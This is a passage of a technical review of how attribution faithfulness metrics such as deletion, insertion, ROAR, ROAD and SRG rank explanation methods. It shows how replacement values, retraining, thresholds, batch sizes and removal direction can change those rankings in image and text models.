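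Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first when the replacement is black, Grad-CAM ranks first when it is minimum intensity or white, and the two tie when attention masking is used. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement, but their data do not establish this for the top two methods. The largest gap between the two is 0.010, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily in every column. When the researchers counted only the first 30% of removal steps with attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout moved ahead of Grad-CAM by 0.110 to 0.117, but those intervals overlap too.

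Variation from scan to scan widens both intervals, so one method may still be better than the other even though the intervals overlap. Poolpol and colleagues do not report the scan-by-scan differences between the methods, so it is unclear whether the replacement value really changes which one ranks higher.

The replacement had a clearer effect on how well the test separates good methods from a random order. With attention masking, all four methods in the table beat the random order by at least 0.095, and none of their intervals overlaps its interval. With black, all the scores lie between 0.346 and 0.358, and every method's interval overlaps that of the random order. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that such an extreme brightness value disrupts the model whichever patches it covers. An evaluator who used only black would have found HiResCAM no better than chance, with a score of 0.358 against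 0.355 for the random order, although the same heatmaps beat the random order with attention masking, scoring 0.417 against 0.512.

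## The search for a neutral way to remove features

Replacing a feature removes information from the model's input and also makes that input unlike anything in the training data. The model's score on such an out-of-distribution input may reveal little about how the model treats ordinary inputs. If the score falls after a replacement, either the lost information or the unfamiliar input could be responsible.

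Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained the same architecture from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, and it classified 63.5% of such photographs correctly. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, so most of the original drop in accuracy came from the images' unfamiliar look.

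Pixel flipping can rank a random heatmap above a real one. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) tested it on a VGG-16 image classifier. Removing pixels in random order lowered the classifier's scores faster than removing them in the order given by Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM produces smooth heatmaps, so its order removes one area at a time, while a random order scatters the removed pixels across the whole photograph. The scattered pixels probably disrupt the network more, whether or not they cover anything important.

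*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) disputes this account of the problem. It points out that, for a single trained model, replacing the features is clearly what caused the score to drop. Training on inputs with replaced features would produce a different model, which would respond differently.

Their own objection is that the model's response to a removed feature partly reflects accidents of training, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains its answers by replacing each word with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for missing text. Every explanation compares the word's score with the mask token's score. No example in the sentiment data contained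 the mask token, so its score depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings.

### Measuring both effects

Picard and colleagues tried to measure unfamiliarity and information removal separately. They measured unfamiliarity as the distance between the network's internal features for an altered image and those of the nearest training example. They measured information removal by the size of the logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. Smaller logits meant that the replacement had removed more information. Among the standard replacement values, those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data, and none did well on both measures.

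Some of this trade-off may come from the measures, which have the original problem too. Logits can shrink because the information is gone, or because the image is so strange that the network no longer responds to the information still in it.

Blücher and colleagues interpret a very similar measurement in the opposite way. They remove patches in random order, average the model's score for the original class, and treat a high average as a sign that the altered images are reliable. Diffusion inpainting did best on this measure. By the standard of Picard and colleagues, however, a replacement that leaves the score high may not have removed much. It is impossible to tell which interpretation is right from a model's output alone.

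The average is still useful for comparing choices. Blücher and colleagues found that it typically varied by 0.188 with the replacement, 0.074 with the number of patches, 0.055 with the model and 0.037 with the shape of the patches. They also compared two networks with the same ResNet50 architecture. The one that had seen many more kinds of altered images in training stayed confident of the right class even when flat colour covered much of the photograph. Whether a grey square is neutral therefore depends on how the network was trained.

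The distance measure also helps explain why insertion rankings changed so little with the replacement value. Picard and colleagues identified the steps that supply 80% of each score. For insertion, these steps used mostly out-of-distribution images, whereas for deletion they were fewer and came early, when most of the photograph was still intact.

Picard and colleagues argue that insertion therefore rewards whichever attribution brings the image back into familiar territory fastest, largely regardless of the starting colour.

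### Retraining after removal

One way to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs is to train a network on them, as Hooker and colleagues do in ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The evaluator computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the 10% of pixels ranked highest by the attribution with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and records its accuracy on the altered test images. The replacement and retraining are repeated at 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores.

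Hooker and colleagues applied this to 18 methods on three datasets and trained five networks for each condition, for a total of 1,350 training runs. Three basic methods (gradient heatmaps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than a random order. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine attributions from noisy copies of an image, did far better.

The weakness of retraining is that the attributions explain the original network, not the retrained ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that redundancy can hide a feature's importance. If two parts of a bird identify the species equally well, a retrained network can learn to use whichever part remains, even if the original network used only the removed part. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing reference images for attributions, concludes that ROAR indicates the key features of a dataset more than those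 of a particular model.

An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues built in support of ROAR shows the difference. It has 16 features, generated as

$$x_i = \frac{a_i z}{10} + d_i\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon_i}{10}$$

The label is whether $z$ is positive, and $a_i$ is zero for all but four features, so only those four carry information about the label. All 16 share the noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first. The accuracy of a least-squares model fell quickly without retraining, but held with retraining until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded the worst possible ranking.

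But the original model does rely on those 12 features. With enough data, least squares gives feature $i$ a weight proportional to

$$a_i - d_i\,\frac{\sum_j a_j d_j}{0.01+\sum_j d_j^2}$$

which is generally not zero when $a_i$ is. The model uses the uninformative features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the informative ones, so removing them brings the noise back. A ranking that puts them first is wrong about which features contain the label, but the drop in accuracy without retraining is a real fact about the model. ROAR gives the better answer about the data, and the ordinary deletion test gives the better answer about this model.

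### Disguising the gap

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and the evaluator paints over it. The retrained network can then predict the answer from the position of the paint, so accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

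They tested how well a mask's shape predicts an image's class on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on only the masks, which record which pixels an attribution method selected but not their colours. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their alternative is ROAD, short for RemOve And Debias, which makes the hole harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

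$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values become unknowns too, and the evaluator solves all the equations together. A little random noise then hides the regular pattern.

Attribution methods can be ranked by removing the most important pixels first or the least important first. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of eight methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01 after retraining. One version of Integrated Gradients came last among four variants in one order and first in the other. With the ROAD fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

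Retraining also made much less difference with the ROAD fill. Rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining step, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

Leakage through the mask probably doesn't fully explain these gains. When the fill was a fixed colour, the two orders disagreed just as much without retraining (0.01), even though a network that has not been retrained cannot have learned what the masks reveal. Unfamiliar inputs are a more likely cause in that case. Some disagreement also remained with the ROAD fill, and Rong and colleagues note that it may be legitimate, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones.

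*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; current version 2026) found that ROAD does not remove ROAR's bias toward blurred attribution maps. Blurring uses no information about the model, so by the data processing inequality it cannot make a map more informative about the model. Yet blurring maps before scoring them improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78, across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect on ROAR, where smoothing its own method's maps brought them level with Grad-CAM.

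The better scores could be deserved despite the theorem, because blurring can average out noise in a map and so improve the order of the pixels without adding information. A simpler comparison by Song and colleagues gives stronger evidence of a bias in ROAR. They removed half the pixels from photographs of birds, either at random or as one randomly placed rectangle. Neither choice used the model, but accuracy after retraining was 71% with scattered pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle. Removing a solid block destroys more information, so ROAR favours attribution methods that produce solid blocks.

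ROAD removes the choice of colour but adds smaller choices of neighbour weights and noise level. The preference for smooth maps is a bigger concern, because it affects the ranking whatever values the evaluator picks. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are alongside its score.

### Painting in plausible content

A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, which should keep the image close to the training data. Picard and colleagues show how this can fail, using the well-known example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful attribution marks the snow, so the deletion test removes the snow first. The generative model then uses the rest of the picture to fill the snow back in. When the test removes the dog, the generative model fills that space with snow too, which adds evidence for the husky. The classifier's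 score barely falls, so the correct attribution looks unfaithful.

They also show two very different masks, one of random pixels and one with a clear structure, that lead to almost the same reconstructed picture, so the two attributions would get similar deletion scores despite selecting different pixels.

The generative model's answer is defensible. Blücher and colleagues distinguish replacements that depend on the rest of the image from replacements that ignore it. Averaging over plausible fills estimates what the classifier would predict from the remaining pixels alone. If the snow on the left can be inferred from the snow on the right, the left side adds little, and a small drop is correct. A replacement that ignores the rest of the image measures how strongly the classifier responds to the pixels themselves, which is the useful measurement for checking whether it relies on snow.

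Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) also object, in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, that generative models are slow and that a picture that looks realistic to people may still be out-of-distribution for the classifier. The results also vary between images and text. Diffusion inpainting kept scores highest in Blücher and colleagues' image experiments, but when Hase and colleagues replaced words with BERT's predictions and averaged over them, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best removal method.

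Qiu and colleagues prefer to keep the unfamiliar images and give them less weight. They multiply the model's score for an altered image $x'$ by

$$q=\frac{h(x')-h(\text{grey})}{h(x)-h(\text{grey})}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $h$ measures how closely the image's features match the nearest class. They designed this mainly for attribution methods but propose it for faithfulness scores as well. It brings back the choice of a replacement colour, because a fully grey image defines the bottom of the scale, and it adds the choice of a detector. Multiplying the scores on a deletion curve by $q$ would also lower them as the images became stranger, which again rewards an attribution for making strange images.

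### An image with no activations

Picard and colleagues argue that a replacement should depend on the model, since networks differ in what they treat as blank, but not on the image, since that lets removed evidence back in. They construct one by searching for an image that produces no activity in the network's penultimate layer:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\min_{\varphi}\big\|f_{\ell}\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|_2^2$$

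Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image. The search holds the strength of each frequency, $r$, at its average in the dataset and changes only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the light and dark bands fall. The evaluator then replaces the removed features with patches of the resulting image.

By their two measures, this image gives a better trade-off than the standard replacements. Much of that follows from how they made it. When the penultimate layer outputs only zeros, the logits equal the last layer's bias terms, which are the same for every image. The distance to the training data is then at most the length of the shortest training feature vector. Both results hold when the new image replaces the whole photograph. They guarantee much less when it replaces only a few patches, as in most steps of a deletion test.

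The method removes the choice of colour but adds a choice of layer and a search that may not find the best image. Picard and colleagues generated very different images for nine networks, so a comparison between two networks would use a different replacement for each. They also do not show that the new image makes the rankings of attribution methods more accurate, which would require knowing the true explanations.

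### Leaving tokens out

With a transformer, an evaluator can remove a feature without replacing it. Each token represents a piece of text or a patch of an image and normally collects information from the others. An attention mask stops the remaining tokens from receiving information from the removed ones. Poolpol and colleagues call this the most principled way to remove part of an image, and in their breast MRI tests it separated real heatmaps from a random order much better than black patches did.

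Good separation isn't enough to show that a removal method is sound, since ROAR also separates a random rectangle from random pixels. Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion inpainting and internal removal had similar effects on a vision transformer's scores and hidden activations. Because the two procedures work very differently, their agreement is some independent evidence that neither is producing an artefact of its own.

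Attention masking still has limits. It doesn't work on convolutional networks such as ResNet50, and it can't remove anything smaller than a token. The remaining image patches usually carry codes for their original positions, so the network can still infer the shape of the gap. And unless the model was trained on inputs with missing tokens, an incomplete set of tokens is itself unlike its training data.

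Hase and colleagues measured how much the removal method affects accuracy on text. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, ten times each on two datasets, then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways. Accuracy fell least with an attention mask or a mask token. It usually fell more when tokens were deleted or their internal values were set to zero. On film reviews, zeroing lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did.

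They then changed the training by adding, for every example in a batch, a copy with the same label that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing tokens, and the method of removing tokens then made little difference. The largest difference they report was 2.2 points, between zeros and an attention mask with 80% of tokens removed. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points.

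Training on masked text also changed the ranking of the explanation methods. The table shows sufficiency in percentage points, where lower is better, on a dataset for predicting whether one sentence follows from another. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Standard BERT | BERT trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel Local Search | −1.7 ± 1.1 | 14.2 ± 1.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 ± 1.5 | 31.0 ± 1.9 |
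| LIME | 20.0 ± 2.0 | 27.1 ± 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 ± 3.3 | 32.9 ± 2.4 |

Anchors, which looks for a small set of tokens that almost always preserves the prediction, beats LIME on the standard model but loses to it on the other model. The intervals do not overlap in either column, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On comprehensiveness, LIME beats Anchors on both models. Parallel Local Search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, still ranks first on sufficiency, as expected, because it searches for the tokens that score best on the metric.

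The metric alone does not explain why Anchors and LIME swap places, because the two columns describe different models. Unlike ROAR, the approach tests the same model that the attributions explain, but its main drawback is that someone has to train that model with the test in mind. An auditor examining a lender's existing model cannot do this. The developer also has to decide how many tokens to hide in training, and the copies with hidden tokens train the model to guess a label from as little as 5% of the text.

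*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of training part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions, such as masking. It must predict the effects of those interventions within a set tolerance, and the model must have encountered them in training or been regularised for them. Under this definition, a masking test is invalid if the model was neither trained on masked inputs nor regularised for masking, however well the attribution predicts the result. The developer still chooses the interventions, but must state them and train the model to handle them.

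### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues take a different approach, which is to accept an imperfect replacement and try to cancel its effect on the score. Let $M$ be the deletion score and $L$ the model's average score when the least important features go first. Their symmetric relevance gain is

$$\mathrm{SRG}=L-M=(L-R)+(R-M)$$

where $R$ is the average for a random order. Higher is better, and a random attribution scores zero on average whatever the replacement.

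The two halves work best under opposite conditions. If the replacement badly distorts the image, $R$ is close to zero, so deletion leaves little room for any method to beat a random order, while $L-R$ leaves plenty. If the replacement distorts the image only slightly, $R$ is high and the reverse holds. In the experiments, as $R$ rose across the set-ups, the gaps between methods widened when the most important features were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and narrowed when the least important were removed first (−0.92).

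Across their 40 set-ups, the combined score gave 7 different rankings, compared with 17 and 23 for the separate orders. The remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom of the ranking. LRP's score also varied much less between set-ups, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 instead of 0.10 or more. An evaluator could therefore use a replacement that takes little compute instead of a diffusion model.

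The subtraction cancels anything that shifts both curves equally, but a replacement value can also change which feature matters more. In the two-feature model $f = 4a + b$, SRG is one third of the difference between the drop from removing the feature ranked first and the drop from removing the other. With zeros as replacements, ranking $a$ first scores 0.33 and ranking $b$ first scores −0.33. With feature averages, the scores are −0.87 and 0.87, so the other ranking now scores higher, as happened with deletion.

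SRG also shares insertion's weakness. Removing features from least to most important produces the same images as inserting them from most to least important, but in reverse order, so with matching settings SRG equals the insertion score minus the deletion score. One of its two terms therefore relies mostly on out-of-distribution images.

Picard and colleagues tested SRG on a ResNet50 with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement values, and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because none of their five replacements removes much information. The larger number of methods in Picard and colleagues' test may also have contributed to the difference, since more pairs could swap ranks. Picard and colleagues plot the rankings but don't measure how closely they agree, so it is unclear how much of the improvement remains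 with a wider range of replacements.

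## Thresholds, step sizes and tolerances

An evaluator must choose how many features to remove as well as how to remove them. The number can reverse the ranking of two explanations even if the removal method works perfectly. Suppose features 1 to 4 contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a model's score, and removing a feature subtracts exactly its contribution. Explanation A ranks the features 1, 4, 2, 3, and explanation B ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. Both are wrong, since A puts the least important feature second and B swaps the top two.

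| Features removed | Total drop for A | Total drop for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.725 |

A scores better on comprehensiveness when the evaluator removes one feature, and B scores better with two or three removed. B also has the higher average over all four steps.

Some evaluators instead keep only the top-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on, until the score comes within a chosen tolerance of the full score. The explanation that needs fewer features wins. With a tolerance of 0.65, the kept features have to score at least 0.35, and A wins because it needs one feature and B needs two. Lowering the tolerance to 0.35 raises the required score to 0.65, and B wins because it still needs two features while A now needs three.

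| Tolerance | Features A needs | Features B needs | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to just under 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 0.6 to just under 0.7 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 0.5 to just under 0.6 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 0.3 to just under 0.5 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 0.2 to just under 0.3 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 0.1 to just under 0.2 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Under 0.1 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

### What averaging does

Averaging over thresholds spares the evaluator from picking one, but every average gives each threshold a weight. If $w_k$ is the weight on the result after $k$ removals, A's lead over B is

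$$0.1\,w_1-0.2\,w_2-0.1\,w_3$$

With equal weights, B wins. A wins whenever $w_1 > 2w_2+w_3$. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether an explanation finds the single most important feature could defend weights that favor A.

Weighting the thresholds equally also gives more weight to features in earlier positions, as in the deletion formula for linear models. Here the weights are in the ratio 4:3:2:1.

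The weights matter only because the two curves cross. If A had the larger drop at every step, it would rank above B at any single threshold and under any average. It would also never need a larger set than B, because in this model the score from keeping some features equals the drop from removing them. Plotting the two curves therefore quickly shows whether the threshold could change a result.

### Percentages of a text

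DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that turning attributions into a rationale requires a threshold. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that scores from different datasets are not comparable if the threshold is based on the average length of each dataset's human rationales. A fixed number of tokens also selects a different share of each text within a dataset, since 30 tokens are 30% of a 100-token review but 3% of a 1,000-token one.

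Their alternative, averaging over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, gives more weight to the top of the ranking. In a 100-token text, the top token is missing in all five cases, tokens ranked 2 to 5 in four, those ranked 6 to 10 in three, those ranked 11 to 20 in two and those ranked 21 to 50 in one. The order of tokens in the bottom half has no effect.

Short texts add a rounding problem. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses film-review sentences that average about 20 tokens, and 1% of 20 tokens is a fifth of a token. In the four-feature example, the winner depends on how the evaluator rounds. At four of the five percentages, the evaluator removes one feature when rounding up and none when rounding down. At the remaining percentage, the evaluator removes two features either way. A wins by 0.42 to 0.38 with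 rounding up, and B wins by 0.14 to 0.10 with rounding down.

Other papers use different percentages. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) averages over 10 to 100% in steps of 10. In the example, B then wins by 0.75 to 0.69 with rounding up. The percentages are taken only of tokens with positive attributions. If one method gives positive values to 30 tokens of a text and another to 10, the 50% step removes 15 tokens for the first method and 5 for the second. The first method will probably get a larger drop even if its ranking is no better.

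*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports results with 1, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the text selected. At 100%, every method selects the whole text, so the results cannot distinguish between methods.

Papers that use the same percentages can still report different scores. DeYoung and colleagues average over six cases, including the one where nothing is removed, which always scores zero. Chan and colleagues leave that case out and divide by five, so their scores would be 20% higher for identical explanations. This cannot change a ranking within either paper, but it could mislead someone comparing scores between the two.

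The choice of *k* also affects how much attribution methods appear to agree. Two random selections of *k* tokens from a text of *n* tokens share a fraction *k*/*n* of their tokens on average, so apparent agreement rises with *k* even between unrelated methods. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) sets *k* separately for each attribution, based on the pattern of its values, which increased agreement, particularly for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. According to the paper, a fixed cut-off such as 0.1 is also problematic because attributions tend to shrink as sentences get longer.

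Researchers still have to choose *k* in newer applications. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines sufficiency and comprehensiveness at a chosen *k*, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies such top-*k* scores to the prompts of six language models.

In one experiment on text, changing the percentage of tokens included in the explanation did not change the top two methods' ranks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) scores an explanation by how much it helps a "student" model learn to imitate the model being explained. With 2,000 training examples, attention-based explanations ranked first and Integrated Gradients second, whether the explanation included the top 5, 10, 20 or 40% of tokens. This is only indirect evidence about faithfulness metrics, because the score does not come from removing tokens.

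### Batches of pixels

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat batches of 14, 28 and 56 pixels as common choices for images of 28 by 28 pixels, and batches of 112, 224 and 448 pixels for ImageNet photographs. The smallest batch in each group requires four times as many model runs as the largest. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) bases the batch size on the image size and uses the same number as the subset size for faithfulness correlation.

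Larger batches obscure more of the ranking, because the order of features within a batch doesn't affect the score. If the evaluator in the four-feature example removes two features at a time, A's drops are 0.5 and 1.0 and B's are 0.7 and 1.0. Ranking feature 1 first no longer raises A's score, and A no longer scores higher than B at any stopping point.

Batch size can also change the scale of the scores. Wickstrøm and colleagues use the area under the curve, and some of their MNIST scores are above 50. Because a probability is at most 1, their default of 28 steps would give an area of at most 28 if each step had a width of 1. They apparently used 56 steps for those scores and counted each step as one unit. On that scale, doubling the batch size roughly halves every method's score, even though the explanations are the same. Dividing the area by the number of steps avoids this.

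*Restricting the Flow* (2020) has the clearest test of batch size with the replacement held fixed. It introduces information-bottleneck attribution methods, which add noise inside the network and measure how much information from each region the prediction needs. The test uses the full ImageNet validation set and removes square tiles of either 8 by 8 or 14 by 14 pixels by replacing them with a constant value. The score, like SRG, is the gap between the two removal orders, so higher is better. The table shows some of the results.

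| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 | ResNet-50, 14×14 | VGG-16, 8×8 | VGG-16, 14×14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample bottleneck (β = 1/k) | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.583 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Readout bottleneck | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 |
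| Occlusion with 14×14 patches | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| Occlusion with 8×8 patches | 0.162 | 0.130 | 0.267 | 0.258 |

Changing the tile size hardly changes the ranking. *Restricting the Flow* lists 14 entries for the ResNet-50, counting variants and a random order, and only 2 of their 91 pairs swap places. For the VGG-16 it lists 17 entries, and 3 of the 136 pairs swap. But one of the ResNet-50 swaps is for first place. The paper's own method leads by 0.008 with the smaller tiles, and Guided Grad-CAM leads by 0.004 with the larger ones. *Restricting the Flow* reasonably calls the scores comparable. It also tuned the bottleneck methods on this same type of score, while the other methods kept the settings their inventors had suggested.

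Occlusion does slightly better when its patch size matches the size of the tiles the test removes. The version with 8 by 8 patches does better with 8 by 8 tiles than with larger ones, while most other methods do better with the larger tiles. It still falls well short of the version with 14 by 14 patches, which wins at both tile sizes.

The larger tiles in this experiment have only about three times the area of the smaller ones. Using single pixels could make a bigger difference. In a separate test, *Restricting the Flow* masked random sets of pixels and correlated their total attribution with the drop in the model's score. With single pixels, all methods scored in the bottom tenth of the scale and were hard to tell apart. With 8 by 8 tiles, scores rose to about 30% of the scale.

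### Where to stop removing

Wickstrøm and colleagues describe removing the whole image as the standard approach. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues follow the 2015 pixel-flipping experiments and stop at 15% of the pixels, because images become less like the training data as more pixels are removed. Stopping early gives every later step a weight of zero. In the four-feature example, A wins if the evaluator stops after one feature, but B wins over the full curve. The 30% cut-off in the breast MRI tests also changed which method came first, though the margin was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

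An intermediate option is to keep the whole curve but give the early part more weight. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of extremely large images, reports a "log-scale Deletion" score. On a logarithmic axis, the stretch from 0.1% to 1% of the pixels is as wide as the stretch from 10% to 100%. This is sensible for a billion-pixel image, where the first million pixels would otherwise fall within a single step, but it can favour a different method than the usual average does.

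A cut-off also makes insertion differ from removing the least important pixels first, although the two tests use the same images over a full curve. If both tests stop after changing 15% of the pixels, insertion uses only images that are at least 85% blank, while removal uses only images that are at least 85% intact.

### Most important or least important first

The direction of removal can reverse the ranking in the four-feature example too. If the evaluator removes only the feature that each explanation ranks last, the remaining score is 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B. A higher score is better here because removing an unimportant feature should make little difference, so B does better. A did better when the evaluator removed only the feature ranked first.

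Over the full curve, B scores better in both directions, and the two directions agree for any additive model. The feature ranked $p$ of $K$ in importance has weight $K-p+1$ in the average drop when the most important features are removed first, and weight $K-p$ in the average remaining score when the least important are removed first.

The first average is therefore larger than the second by the sum of all the contributions divided by $K$, and this difference is the same for every explanation. When the two directions disagree over a full curve in a real network, this must be because the effect of removing a feature depends on which others have already been removed.

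Redundancy is a common reason why removing the top-ranked pixels and keeping only those pixels give inconsistent scores. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) considers a photograph of a ship and an attribution whose top pixels are scattered. Removing those pixels hardly hurts the classifier, and keeping only them also works well, because neighbouring pixels hold much the same information. The attribution therefore scores poorly on the first test and well on the second, and the paper argues that this inconsistency is justified. *Restricting the Flow* adds that removing the most important tiles first rewards finding whatever disrupts the network fastest, which need not be meaningful content, while removing the least important tiles first rewards finding areas that are sufficient for the classification.

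Experimental results differ on how much the direction matters. Rong and colleagues found that the rankings from the two directions were unrelated with a fixed colour but correlated at 0.58 with the ROAD fill, even without retraining. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports that, with the same blurred replacement, RISE beat Grad-CAM when the most important pixels were replaced first and lost to it when the least important were replaced first.

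In the broadest comparison, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on three image datasets with three networks each. The rankings from the two directions did not correlate above 0.8 in any of the nine combinations. With the direction fixed, the correlation passed 0.8 in 2 of 18 cases when they changed the network and in 5 of 18 when they changed the dataset. Changing the direction therefore disturbed the ranking at least as much as changing the network.

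A correlation can fall below 0.8 without much disagreement. If one of eight methods moves four places in the ranking, the correlation drops to 0.76. Chance is probably not the main cause of the low correlations, though, because rankings barely changed between late stages of training the same network. Duan and colleagues also tried the fill that Rong and colleagues recommend on two of the nine combinations, and the correlation between the two directions still did not exceed 0.8.

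*Learn to Rank* (2026) provides a counterexample. With black as the replacement, nine of the methods it compares have nearly the same order on deletion and insertion, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.95. The rankings differ only because LeGrad is fifth on deletion and seventh on insertion. The top two methods are the same on both, so someone choosing a method from this table could use either direction.

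Gevaert and colleagues also conclude that the two directions are largely redundant, and suggest using only one to save time. But they average the correlations between metric scores over the attribution methods, which appears to measure whether the two directions agree on which images have good explanations. This does not show that both directions would produce the same ranking of methods, so it does not contradict the results of Rong or Duan and their colleagues.

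### Stopping when the prediction changes

Some metrics avoid a fixed number of features by removing features until the predicted class changes. Chan and colleagues test two decision-flip metrics on text. One checks whether removing the single most important token changes the predicted class. The other records the fraction of tokens that must be removed before the class changes, so lower is better.

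Gevaert and colleagues apply the same idea to images with Minimal Subset Deletion. The reverse metric, Minimal Subset Insertion, counts how many of the top-ranked pixels an evaluator has to restore to a blank image before the model predicts the original class again. They introduced these metrics because removing pixels can change the prediction by raising another class's score, even if the original class's score barely changes.

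There is still a tolerance, but the runner-up class's score now sets it. Suppose a second class in the four-feature example has a constant score of 0.65. Removing feature 1 lowers the first class's score to 0.6, so A needs one removal to change the prediction and B needs two. If the second class scores 0.45 instead, A needs three removals and B still needs two. The ranking reverses, although the two explanations and the first class's scores are unchanged. Averaging over a dataset therefore mixes strict tests on inputs where the model was confident with lenient tests on inputs where it was nearly undecided.

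Chan and colleagues measured how well each metric separates real explanations from random ones. For each of three text datasets and two networks, they built 8,000 pairs of explanations, one from an attribution method and one with random values. They counted how often each metric scored the real explanation as better. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
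|---|---|---|
| Class changes after removing the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| Fraction of tokens needed to change the class | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |

A tie counts as a failure, and most pairs tie because removing one token rarely changes the class, so the figures of 8.1% and 10.5% do not mean that the metric usually favours random explanations. Ties also affect the second decision-flip metric. If the model gives an empty text the same class as the original, the prediction may never change, and every explanation then gets the worst possible score. Chan and colleagues recommend sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which also need only 5 runs of the model per text, compared with an average of 39 for the second metric.

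In one of their examples, a convolutional network classifies the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four explanations, LIME's ranks best on the fraction of tokens that must be removed to change the class and worst on sufficiency. The explanation made by removing one word at a time ranks worst on the first metric and best on the second. The other two rank second and third on both. The threshold is not the only possible reason for the swap, since one metric removes the top tokens and the other keeps them.

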